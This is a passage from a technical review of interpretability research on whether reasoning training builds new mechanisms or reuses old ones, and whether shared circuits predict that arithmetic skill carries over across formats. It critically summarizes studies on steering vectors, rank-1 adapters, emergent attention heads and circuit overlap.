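They then found the words that activated each feature most and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. This should have had little effect on a feature that detected reasoning. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features responded, counting weak responses with a d as low as 0.2. In the 14 main combinations together, 44% of the features responded strongly (a d of at least 0.8) and another 30% responded less strongly.

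For features that didn't respond, the researchers used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to guess what each one detected and write counterexamples. These included passages without reasoning that raised the feature above half of its usual maximum, and paraphrases that kept the reasoning but reduced the feature to less than 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 features tested this way met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases that open a plan, and others to formal expository wording, such as "We are given".

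Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why sparse dictionaries might favour such cues. Suppose an activation vector contains a cue of length 1 in one fixed direction, and reasoning content that also has length 1 but is spread evenly over 100 other directions, with 0.1 in each. If all the directions are perpendicular, the best reconstruction under a sparsity penalty of λ reduces every component by λ/2 and removes those smaller than this. With λ at 0.3, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.85, while all 100 pieces of the reasoning content disappear. The example is much simpler than a real model, but the researchers prove a similar result for dictionaries that limit the number of active features instead. Crosscoders use the same two kinds of sparsity, so they may share this tendency.

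These strict tests may reject some features that do take part in reasoning. For example, the word "Wait" might cause a model to recheck its work, and a feature that responds to the word could also contribute to the check. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features and allow that reasoning may be distributed over many. The sets of features that Shi and colleagues found could be an example. They avoided choosing features by their association with particular words, but their paper doesn't describe what activates the chosen features or report a word-insertion test.

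Steering gives mixed evidence. When Ma and colleagues steered three candidate features in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, none improved its score on AIME or GPQA, and one lowered the GPQA score from 37.9% to 13.6%. But they pushed each feature to twice its maximum activation, which may have damaged the model.

*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more positive result. The researchers searched for reasoning features separately on GSM8K (mathematics), GPQA (science) and BigBenchHard (mixed multi-step tasks), and the three lists of 25 candidates partly overlapped. Steering with a feature from GSM8K improved scores on GSM8K and BigBenchHard. Steering with one from GPQA also improved scores on those two benchmarks, but not on GPQA itself. The researchers suggest that the feature makes a model reason step by step, which helps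 on GSM8K and BigBenchHard but not much on GPQA.

A feature like this could carry a gain across domains without containing any skill. If reinforcement learning on mathematics made it more active, the model would write out its steps more often in other subjects too, and its scores would rise wherever that helps. The experiment steers models without comparing them before and after training, so whether reinforcement learning strengthens the feature remains untested.

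## Does reasoning training build new mechanisms or reuse old ones?

Reasoning training could reuse a mechanism, meaning a part of the model's computation that produces a particular kind of step, such as checking a result. For example, a feature that makes the model write out its steps could exist before training and become more active afterwards. Training could also build a mechanism that the base model lacked. The difference seems relevant to whether gains are general, because a mechanism that formed in pretraining might already serve many subjects.

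The answer may depend on the kind of training. Several studies use distilled models, which learned through SFT to reproduce the answers of a stronger model, often DeepSeek-R1. A distilled model can learn behaviors its base model never showed, whereas reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already sometimes produces.

### A direction that comes before backtracking

Reasoning models often backtrack, which means that they drop one line of thought and try another, typically after a word such as "Wait". Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of this habit in a distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B. They had another language model mark the backtracking in the distilled model's answers, then computed a direction from the activations at layer 10:

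direction = average activation shortly before backtracking − average activation overall

The best results came from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually around the start of the previous sentence. The researchers computed the direction twice from the same texts, once with the distilled model's activations and once with the base model's. The two directions were similar (cosine similarity of about 0.74). Adding either one to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" more often, but neither made the base model backtrack.

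The base model therefore seems to represent something that distillation connected to a new behaviour, which means distillation reused a representation but not a complete mechanism. It is unclear what the direction represents. It doesn't directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but", so later layers must turn it into backtracking. The direction is active in much of the text, including where no backtracking follows, and backtracking sometimes occurs without it. Ward and colleagues found that adding random noise also made the distilled model write "Wait" more often, though the direction had a clearly larger effect. They studied only one model, and they describe the direction as one component of the mechanism.

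### Steering a base model at chosen moments

A stronger test of reuse is to rebuild a reasoning model's gain from mechanisms in its base model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, did this for nine pairs of models, in three steps:

1. They averaged the reasoning model's activations over each sentence of its answers and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. It had only 5 to 15 features, each meant to capture one category of reasoning step.
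2. They ran both models on the reasoning model's text and found the tokens where the two models preferred different next tokens. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards the reasoning model's choice at those tokens. A small network learned how strongly to apply it.
3. They let the base model write new answers. Wherever the models preferred different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined the category, and the researchers added that category's vector to the base model.

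They call the combination a hybrid model and measure how much of the gain it recovers:

share recovered = (hybrid score − base score) / (reasoning model's score − base score)

The results on MATH500 for six of the pairs were:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
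| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Distillation | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across MATH500, GSM8K and a third set of mathematics problems, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gain for the four models trained by reinforcement learning alone. The paper reports 11% for the four distilled models, which matches the average for MATH500 and GSM8K, but including the third set lowers it to about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation changes the mechanisms themselves.

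The experiments with hybrid models included the kind of control that Shi and colleagues' study of crosscoder features lacked. For two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77% of the gain on MATH500 and GSM8K. Choosing the category at random reduced this to 20–28%. Replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the hybrids worse than the base models. This is good evidence that the vectors trigger something useful in the base models, and that it matters which vector the hybrid uses.

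The evidence for a difference between reinforcement learning and distillation is weaker. Distilled models chose a different token from their base models more often, so the hybrids had to steer 12% to 24% of tokens, compared with 5% to 12% for reinforcement learning. The low recovery for distilled models could mean that distillation built new mechanisms, or that a few vectors can't reproduce a very different way of writing. The researchers acknowledge that a better method of finding vectors might recover more.

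Some of the recovered gain may also have little to do with reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter base model scored slightly lower than the 7-billion-parameter one on both MATH500 and GSM8K. Since the larger model is unlikely to know less mathematics, both models probably often failed to give a complete answer to the researchers' prompt, and steering partly corrected this. The hybrid also needs the reasoning model to run beside it and flag each token where the two disagree, which gives the base model a hint about where it may be going wrong as well as a cue to use a particular kind of step.

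### Adding the same vector at every token

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train the vectors directly. They froze all the weights and added one trainable vector to the output of each layer. The average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent, were:

| Model | Base, random sampling | Base, most probable token | Trained vectors | Full training |
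|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 24.8 | 42.9 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.7 | 21.5 | 25.8 | 26.4 |

The vectors nearly matched full training in both models. Each vector is the same for every token and every problem, so the frozen weights must determine when the model checks a step. This is strong evidence for reuse, and it makes it less clear that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use its mechanisms. In these models, much of that timing may have been in place before training, and adding a constant vector may have been enough to activate it.

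The scores in the table also depend heavily on how tokens are chosen. The trained models chose each token at random according to its probability. When the base models always took the most probable token instead, their scores rose by about a third of the full gain from training in Qwen and two-thirds in Llama. Training may therefore have helped partly by making the models less likely to choose improbable tokens.

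Sinii and colleagues trained the vectors one layer at a time to find out what they do. In Qwen, the vector at the last layer alone raised the score from 14.3% to 29.4%. It mostly increased the probability that an answer would begin with "To". Putting "To" at the start of the base model's answers raised its accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the gain from that vector. The word probably helps because it often opens a worked solution ("To find the area, ..."). In Llama, the corresponding word was "Step", and the effect was smaller.

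The vector at the second-to-last layer worked differently. In Qwen, it acted mainly through the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, and barely affected how information moved between tokens. It made words such as "calculations" more likely relative to "solution", which may keep the model from ending too early. It also made line breaks and the symbols that begin code comments more likely. The researchers best understand the most superficial part of the gain. They haven't worked out how vectors at middle layers produced the best single-layer scores, about 40%.

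Vectors trained on one model often worked in related ones. Vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse. The successful transfers suggest that instruction training preserved the mechanisms behind the gain. They don't show that these mechanisms help outside mathematics, because all six benchmarks tested mathematics.

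### A small adapter trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers

Distillation can also work through a small change to the weights. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1, using the smallest possible form of LoRA. For each weight matrix W, it adds two trained vectors, a and b:

new output = Wx + (a · x) b

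The vector a detects a pattern in the input x, and the strength of the match determines how much of b the adapter adds. There were 448 of these adapters, with less than 0.03% as many trainable numbers as the base model. They recovered most of the gain from training all the weights on the same data:

| Benchmark | Original model | Rank-1 LoRA | Full training | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
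| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA (science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The result is consistent with reuse, since such a small addition must rely heavily on the existing network. But an adapter responds to its input, unlike a constant vector, so it can create a new connection between something the model detects and something it does. Training could have connected the backtracking direction to backtracking in this way.

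Because each adapter produces a single number per token, the researchers could look for the texts that activated it most. The adapters responded more often than ordinary MLP units to mathematical symbols, problem instructions, statements of the answer and phrases typical of written reasoning. One responded to "Wait", and another to the numbers that mark positions in the names of molecules. A sparse autoencoder trained on all 448 values yielded mostly features for mathematical operators, numbers, formatting and words that direct the reasoning. The adapters therefore seem to include both habits that could help in many subjects and habits specific to mathematics or chemistry.

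Another language model wrote these labels, which describe when an adapter is active, not what it contributes. The researchers tried to test the adapters' effects by steering, but they had to push the adapters to more than 50 times their normal strength to see much change, and they call the results inconclusive. Removing all the adapters in the MLPs severely lowered the scores, in one case below the original model's. Removing all the adapters in the attention heads lowered the scores less, and the model still did better than the original.

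### Attention heads that appear during training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) argue in *Thinking Sparks!* that training does build new parts. They mapped circuits in Qwen models before and after training, and call an attention head "emergent" if it belongs to the trained model's circuit but not to the base model's. During SFT on mathematics, many heads emerged, about half of them in the first 100 steps, and most remained to the end. During GRPO, fewer emerged, and they appeared and disappeared as the reward rose and fell.

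Park and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with GRPO mainly makes better use of existing pathways, while SFT and distillation add new ones. The contrast was weaker in a small Llama model, where GRPO also brought in many attention heads. As in earlier comparisons, SFT used a much higher learning rate than GRPO (40 times higher in the main Qwen experiment), which may explain some of the difference.

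A head that is new to a circuit may not be a new mechanism, because it may have done the same thing in the base model with too little influence to be included in the circuit. The circuits also depend on the texts used to find them. For the trained model, the researchers compared a typical opening from a reasoning model ("Okay, so I have this problem") with a typical opening from the base model ("To determine the ..."). For the base model, they reversed the comparison. Some emergent heads may therefore respond to the style of the opening rather than help solve the problem.

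To test whether the heads matter, the researchers switched off 5 to 10 at a time in two distilled models. The scores, in percent, were:

| Model | Heads switched off | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | Emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Found only in the base model's circuit | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
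| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | Emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | Found only in the base model's circuit | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |

In the smaller model, switching off the emergent heads lowered every score, but switching off the base model's heads lowered scores more on GPQA and on AMC, another American mathematics competition. In the larger model, switching off the emergent heads raised three of the four scores. The smaller model's fall from 30.0% to 26.6% on AIME 2024 is a difference of one problem, and its GPQA scores are all below chance. The results don't support a consistent role for the emergent heads.

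Tests on attention heads that emerged during GRPO on GSM8K are no clearer. Halving the strength of these heads in the base model lowered its AIME 2024 score from 13.3% to 3.3% but raised its score on a set of MATH problems from 56% to 63%. Strengthening them by 30% also raised the MATH score, to 60%. If weakening and strengthening the heads both help, the test can't show what they contribute.

### Switching between latent states

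Reasoning training might also change the order in which a model uses its mechanisms. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, describe an answer as a path through a few hidden states. They recorded the activations at the end of each sentence and compressed them into a shorter vector, z. They then fitted a model in which each state s has its own rule for predicting the next sentence's vector:

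next z = A_s z + b_s + random noise

A table of probabilities determines which state comes next. The researchers compared three distilled models and QwQ-32B with their base models, so none of the reasoning models had reinforcement learning alone. Averaged over four benchmarks, the changes from base model to reasoning model were:

| Base model | States in use | Chance of staying in the same state | Distance from random switching |
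|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 70% → 82% | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 78% → 79% | 0.39 → 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 78% → 77% | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 74% → 79% | 0.55 → 0.60 |

The last column adds little to the other two, although it is the most consistent result and the researchers take it as evidence that training reorganised the models' reasoning. If a model with K states stays in its current state with probability p and otherwise moves to any other state with equal probability, its distance from random switching is exactly p − 1/K. Putting the first two columns into this formula gives every figure in the last column to within 0.02. So the data show that two models used about twice as many states, while the other two mainly became more likely to stay in the same state.

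These differences could come from the text rather than from how a model processes it. Each model wrote its own answers, and a distilled model's answers probably contain more changes of direction. The pattern held when the researchers used only problems that both models had solved, so correctness doesn't explain it, but writing style still could. Running both models on the same answers, as in the backtracking study, would separate the effects of text and processing.

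Harrasse and colleagues also transferred the dynamics of a reasoning model to the base model. They fitted the states to the reasoning model, then repeatedly nudged the base model's activations towards the transitions the reasoning model would make. The base model solved some difficult problems that it had consistently failed without the nudges. This suggests that it could already carry out the necessary steps, which supports reuse even in models that learned by distillation. But this test, like Shi and colleagues' amplification test, needs problems that the base model could already solve.

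### Does reuse make a gain general?

The evidence that reinforcement learning reuses old mechanisms is fairly strong, because frozen base models nearly match the trained ones with only a few added vectors. For distillation, the evidence is mixed. But whether a mechanism is new or reused doesn't determine whether the gain is general. The base model could already start answers with "To", and making it do so more often may help only where a worked solution is useful. A new mechanism could be widely useful, for instance if distillation taught a model to test its conclusions against the facts in the question.

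Few of the studies tested whether the same component contributes to the gain in different subjects:

| Component | Training | Where researchers tested it | Does it matter in more than one domain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking direction | Distillation | Counts of "wait" and "hmm" | Unknown, because the tests didn't measure correct answers |
| Category vectors | Reinforcement learning, distillation or both | Three mathematics benchmarks | Untested |
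| One vector per layer | Reinforcement learning | Six mathematics benchmarks | Untested |
| Rank-1 adapters | Distillation | Mathematics and science | As a large group, but not individually |
| Emergent heads | Distillation | Mathematics and science | Not consistently |
| Latent states | Distillation, or SFT then reinforcement learning | Mathematics and MMLU-Pro | The same states appear in both, but their effect on the gain is uncertain |

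The rank-1 adapters provide the best evidence of general gains, since removing those in the MLPs hurt performance in both mathematics and science. But this removed 192 adapters together, and different ones may have helped with each subject. It is also unclear whether the science result is a case of transfer, because the adapter for the names of molecules shows that the training data included some chemistry.

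Only the latent states were compared between mathematics and a broad set of subjects. The researchers learned to compress activations from GSM8K, applied the same method to MMLU-Pro, and found similar states. The similarity could reflect the stages of any written solution, such as setting up a problem and stating the answer. The researchers also used the states, along with other signals, to discard unpromising answers early. Compared with taking the most common of several complete answers, this raised accuracy by an average of 5.7 points on the mathematics benchmarks but only 0.8 on MMLU-Pro, where one of the three models got worse. Even when two domains have similar states, those states may therefore be less useful for predicting success in one domain than in the other.

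Venhoff and colleagues distinguish between a mechanism and when the model uses it, which suggests another way that reuse could produce a narrow gain. A base model may be able to check its work in any subject, but mathematics training might teach it to do so only after an equation. Their categories came from questions in many subjects but still leaned towards mathematics, and some were dedicated to numerical calculation. The researchers say this makes other subjects hard to test.

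Behavioural results are also a reason not to treat reuse as a sign of generality. In *When Domains Interact*, GRPO on mathematics hardly improved puzzle scores, although the gains should have spread reliably if reinforcement learning mostly reuses old mechanisms and those mechanisms are always general. Ren and colleagues obtained wide gains from SFT on long worked solutions, which seems more likely than reinforcement learning to add new mechanisms.

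## Do shared circuits predict that a skill carries over?

Even if a model reuses an old mechanism after training, the mechanism may help in only one subject. Researchers can study this more directly by finding the circuit a model uses for one kind of problem, measuring how much of it the model also uses for another kind, and checking whether the overlap correlates with success. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) did this for arithmetic in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. Much of the internal evidence depends on the assumption that a skill carries over wherever the model uses the parts that produce it. The 2026 experiment tests this assumption, though it doesn't involve reasoning training.

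### The same sums in digits and in words

The researchers wrote 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in four formats: digits (44 + 22 =), English words ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"), Spanish words and Italian words. They gave the problems, along with one solved example in the same format, to 13 base models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. Every model did best in digits, and none did better in Spanish than in English or in Italian than in Spanish.

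The calculation is the same in all four formats. If a model can add 44 and 22 in digits but not in words, it either fails to apply an ability it has or makes a mistake reading the number words or writing the result.

### Attribution patching

To find out which parts of a model matter for an answer, researchers often use activation patching. They copy an activation from one run of the model into another and see how the output changes. Testing every unit this way would take a separate run for each, so de Varda and colleagues used a faster approximation called attribution patching. They applied it to the individual units inside each MLP, in five steps:

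1. Take a problem x, such as 44 + 22, and its sign-flipped version x′, 44 − 22. Record the model's own answer to each, whether it is right or wrong.
2. For any prompt z, measure how strongly the model prefers the first answer to the second:

   m(z) = ln P(answer to x, given z) − ln P(answer to x′, given z)

3. Rescale this preference so that it is 0 on the sign-flipped prompt and 1 on the original:

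   M(z) = (m(z) − m(x′)) / (m(x) − m(x′))

4. Estimate how much M would rise if the model, while reading x′, had the activation that a unit takes on x:

   score = (activation on x − activation on x′) × gradient of M

5. Average each unit's scores over all the problems in one format. The 1% of units with the highest averages form the circuit for that format.

The gradient is the rate at which M changes as the unit's activation changes while the model reads x′. Suppose a unit has an activation of 0.5 on 44 − 22 and 2.5 on 44 + 22, and the gradient is 0.03. Its score is (2.5 − 0.5) × 0.03 = 0.06, so copying this activation should shift the model's preference 6% of the way towards its answer for 44 + 22. The estimate assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in activation, which makes it possible to score every unit with two forward passes and one backward pass.

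Many versions of this method use the correct answers in step 2. In a format where the model is usually wrong, that would pick out units that favour an answer the model doesn't give. Using the model's own answers avoids this. The scores cover only the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer, so they miss any computation at earlier tokens.

### Overlap across formats and models

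The researchers measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity. If two circuits were random sets of 1% of the units, a given unit would be in both with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. It would be in at least one with a probability of 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0199. The expected overlap is the first probability divided by the second, 0.0001 / 0.0199, or about 0.005. The actual overlaps with the numeric circuit were much larger:

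| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the numeric circuit | Multiple of chance | Share of the numeric circuit's units in both | Correlation of overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 29 | about 25% | 0.75 (p = 0.003) |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 16 | about 14% | 0.58 (p = 0.04) |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 14 | about 13% | 0.47 (p = 0.10) |

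The format with the most overlap also had the highest accuracy, and the three formats ranked in the same order by overlap in every model. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but there are only three formats to rank. The models also probably saw far more English than Spanish or Italian in pretraining, which could raise both overlap and accuracy without one causing the other.

The last column compares models within a format. Models with more overlap tended to be more accurate, though the Italian result is not statistically significant. With only 13 models, the correlations are imprecise: the standard 95% intervals are about 0.34 to 0.92 for English and −0.11 to 0.81 for Italian, so the data don't establish that the relationship is weaker in Italian. Seven of the models are from the Qwen or Llama families, so the 13 models are not independent cases. Larger models might also have both more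 overlap and better arithmetic in words, and these correlations don't separate the effect of overlap from that of size.

### Which answers will be right?

Comparing individual problems within one model avoids that difficulty, because the model's size and training are the same for every problem. For each problem in words, de Varda and colleagues added up the scores of the units in the numeric circuit and called the sum the problem's loading. Correct answers had significantly higher loadings than wrong ones in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. The median correlations between loading and correctness were 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29, so loading alone accounts for roughly 8% to 14% of the variation in correctness in a typical model.

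The researchers conclude that they can predict failure more confidently than success from how strongly a problem engages the numeric circuit. When a problem barely engaged the circuit, the model almost always got it wrong. The model was more likely to be right when a problem engaged the circuit strongly, but it still often failed, perhaps because it misread a number word or wrote the result incorrectly.

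Part of this asymmetry comes from how rarely the models succeed. At the median accuracy in Italian, somebody who always predicted failure would be right 93% of the time without looking inside the model. Outcomes also become less certain as loading rises because accuracy rises too. The entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of an outcome is 0.29 bits when the chance of success is 5%, and 1 bit when it is 50%. Loading is useful for separating problems with almost no chance of success from those with some chance.

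The researchers also ran the intervention directly instead of approximating it. While a model read the sign-flipped prompt, they replaced the activations in the numeric circuit with those from the original prompt and measured how much of the original preference returned. More of it returned on problems the model answered correctly. This correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and significant in 32. Random units from the same layers gave much weaker correlations. These results confirm that the circuit has more influence on problems the model solves. But the intervention only moves the model between two answers it already gives, so it doesn't show that engaging the circuit more strongly would correct a wrong answer.

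Two further checks used Llama-3.1-8B. In the first, a circuit found using numeric problems that the model got wrong barely predicted its success on problems written in words (correlations of −0.05 to 0.11), while a circuit found using problems it got right predicted it better (0.30 to 0.38). In the second, the samples for every format had 80% correct answers, and the circuit from any format predicted success in every other format (0.26 to 0.53). The numeric circuit therefore has no special status, and digits are a convenient starting point because the models do well with them.

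### Probes and the model's own uncertainty

Circuit loading is worth the effort only if it predicts better than simpler methods. On Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers compared it with two probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. They trained the probes on 2,000 numeric problems to predict whether the model would answer correctly, then applied them to problems in words. They also compared circuit loading with two measures of the model's confidence: the average log-probability of its answer, and answer entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible first tokens of the answer.

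With all five predictors in one regression, the shares of the variation in correctness that the analysis assigned to the two main ones were:

| Format | Circuit loading | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Loading did at least as well as both probes, even though the probes were trained on labelled answers and loading needs none. Answer entropy also needs no labels, takes only one ordinary run, and predicted better than loading in Spanish and Italian, but loading still added significant information in all three formats. Entropy is the easier choice if the only goal is to decide whether to trust an answer. Loading is more relevant to explaining a gain because it connects success to particular units, while entropy measures only the model's uncertainty.

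### Does the circuit stay the same as problems grow?

In an earlier study, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) varied the structure of the problems instead of their format. Sun reasoned that a model that has learned one method for addition should use the same circuit for short and long numbers. If it has a separate method for each length, it will fail at lengths it has no method for.

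For each kind of problem, Sun scored every connection between two components by the average change in a measure of the model's performance when that connection is removed. Two kinds of problem use similar circuits if ranking the connections by score gives a similar order for both, as measured by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical. This method does not require a cut-off for which connections belong to a circuit.

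In the main experiment, Gemma-2-2B added two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. At a similarity threshold of 0.6, the combinations fell into about five groups. Problems with the longer number first were in a different group from those with the longer number second, although the order doesn't change the sum. Accuracy also differed between the two orders, by more than 20% in some cases. It fell steeply from six digits plus six to six digits plus seven, which were also in different groups, and declined smoothly within each group.

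These results suggest that where the circuit changes, a skill stops carrying over to longer problems and to problems that the model could solve by combining easier ones. But the number of groups depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.4 there is one group, which Sun takes as a sign that some components matter for all arithmetic. As the threshold approaches 1, every combination becomes its own group, so it is hard to say whether the model has one addition circuit or many.

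A second experiment complicates the prediction. Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, evaluated logical expressions made of "True", "False" and operators such as "not". When "not" was the only operator, parentheses did not change the correct answer, but the model used a different circuit for expressions with parentheses, and adding them lowered its accuracy by 40%. When expressions combined "not" and "and", the model also used different circuits, but its accuracy stayed about the same. Sun argues that different circuits are appropriate in the second case because parentheses can change the meaning. This is reasonable, but it means we can predict failure from a difference between circuits only if we already know that the two kinds of problem need the same method. That is much less clear for a proof and a logic puzzle than for 7 + 52 and 52 + 7.

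### Do signals of success transfer between tasks?

A model might represent progress towards an answer similarly in mathematics and logic, even if the two don't share a method. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) examined this in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, using 25 tasks of six types: arithmetic, logical, temporal, spatial, causal and linguistic. They had two instruction-tuned models write out their reasoning and saved the hidden state at each token. They then copied each state into a second run, in which they prompted the model to answer immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the model now answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't.

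For each task, they trained a probe to tell recovering states from failed ones and tested it on other tasks. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a probe ranks a random recovering state above a random failed one. Chance is 0.5.

| Where the researchers tested the probe | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same task | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Another task of the same type | 0.71 | 0.67 |
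| A task of a different type | 0.65 | 0.62 |

In each model, the probes did better than chance on 587 of the 600 pairs of different tasks, so some of the signal is shared. But it is much weaker across tasks, and weakest when probes transfer to or from arithmetic. In Llama, probes trained on arithmetic scored 0.55 to 0.60 on other types of task, while probes transferred among the other five types scored 0.62 to 0.75. This matters for reasoning training because much of it uses mathematics, which had the least in common with other subjects in these models.

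The shared signal may also have little to do with reasoning. A state near the end of the written reasoning is probably more likely to contain the answer, so a probe could do well on a new task partly by detecting that the model has nearly finished.

Mehrafarin and Konstas also tried to use the states to improve direct answers. For each question, they built a direction from its own recovering and failed states and rotated the final state of the direct prompt towards it. Average accuracy rose from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen. These gains depend on knowing the right answers, which the researchers used to label the states as recovering or failed. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, the gains vanished, with accuracy at 46% in Llama and 50% in Qwen. The models therefore have a partly shared signal of success, but in these experiments the researchers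 found no shared direction that produces success, even within one task.

### One task can have many circuits

Using overlap to predict whether a skill carries over assumes that a model has one circuit per task and that researchers can find it. Chen, Jin and colleagues challenge this assumption in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026). They studied GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on a standard test in which John and Mary go to a shop, John gives something away, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. After finding one circuit for the task, they searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Each circuit chose the right name 100% of the time when all connections outside it were switched off.

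If a single task can have two circuits this different, low overlap between the circuits for two tasks doesn't show that the model solves them differently. But the two circuits were not fully independent. They shared about twice as many connections as the roughly 46 expected for random sets of the same sizes. Removing either one from the full model also lowered accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing between two names. If the other circuit had been a complete backup, accuracy should have stayed higher.

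The researchers found that a core of just three connections could reach 86.7% accuracy alone. Removing any one of the three from the full model made almost no difference, but removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. Jaccard similarity counts every connection equally, so it could easily miss a small but important shared core like this. But when the researchers split the task into its two sentence patterns, they found good circuits for each pattern that used none of the three connections.

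The arithmetic study is less exposed to this problem than it may seem, because it used attribution patching, which gives every unit a score. The search by Chen and colleagues instead looks for any sufficient set of connections, and there may be many. But they also tested a version of attribution patching that scores connections, and the circuit it found changed when they replaced only the names in the prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a related result for subject-verb agreement. In all five models, circuits from different groups of prompts overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated samples of the same group, so the apparent differences between groups were mostly noise from the search.

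De Varda and colleagues' overlap of 0.145 also needs to be compared with the overlap between circuits from two separate samples of numeric problems, which the paper doesn't report. If that baseline were 0.9, an overlap of 0.145 would be modest. If it were 0.2, the English circuit would be almost as similar to the numeric one as two numeric circuits are to each other.

### Averages can hide separate mechanisms

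Attribution patching averages scores over many problems, so a circuit can combine mechanisms that the model never uses together. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) demonstrate this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They measured each circuit's faithfulness, meaning how much of the full model's preference for the right answer remains when only the circuit is working normally:

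faithfulness = (circuit's preference − preference with no circuit) / (full model's preference − preference with no circuit)

A score of 1 matches the full model and a score of 0 means that the circuit contributes nothing. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found circuits for addition, for remembering which object was in which box, and for an equal mixture of the two:

| Circuit from | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
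|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| The mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two rows show that neither single-task circuit works on the other task, so the model doesn't use one mechanism for both, although the last row alone might suggest that it does. Yet 28% of the connections in the mixed circuit belonged to both single-task circuits, so circuits can overlap substantially even when nothing carries over.

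The same problem can arise within a task. Rai and colleagues made 136 comparisons between variants of the same task, such as sentences with two people and with three. In 43 comparisons, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the circuits did, and in 7 neither did. The median overlap was 0.54 in the first group, 0.55 in the second and 0.45 in the third, so overlap was lower where neither circuit transferred but didn't distinguish two-way transfer from one-way transfer.

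"Transfer" here means that a circuit found on one variant also explains the model's behaviour on another, not that training on one variant improves the other. This is still a better test of a shared mechanism than counting the parts two circuits share. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) also distinguishes structural from functional overlap. It measures functional overlap by running the model on task A with only task B's circuit intact, then dividing the result by what A's own circuit achieves.

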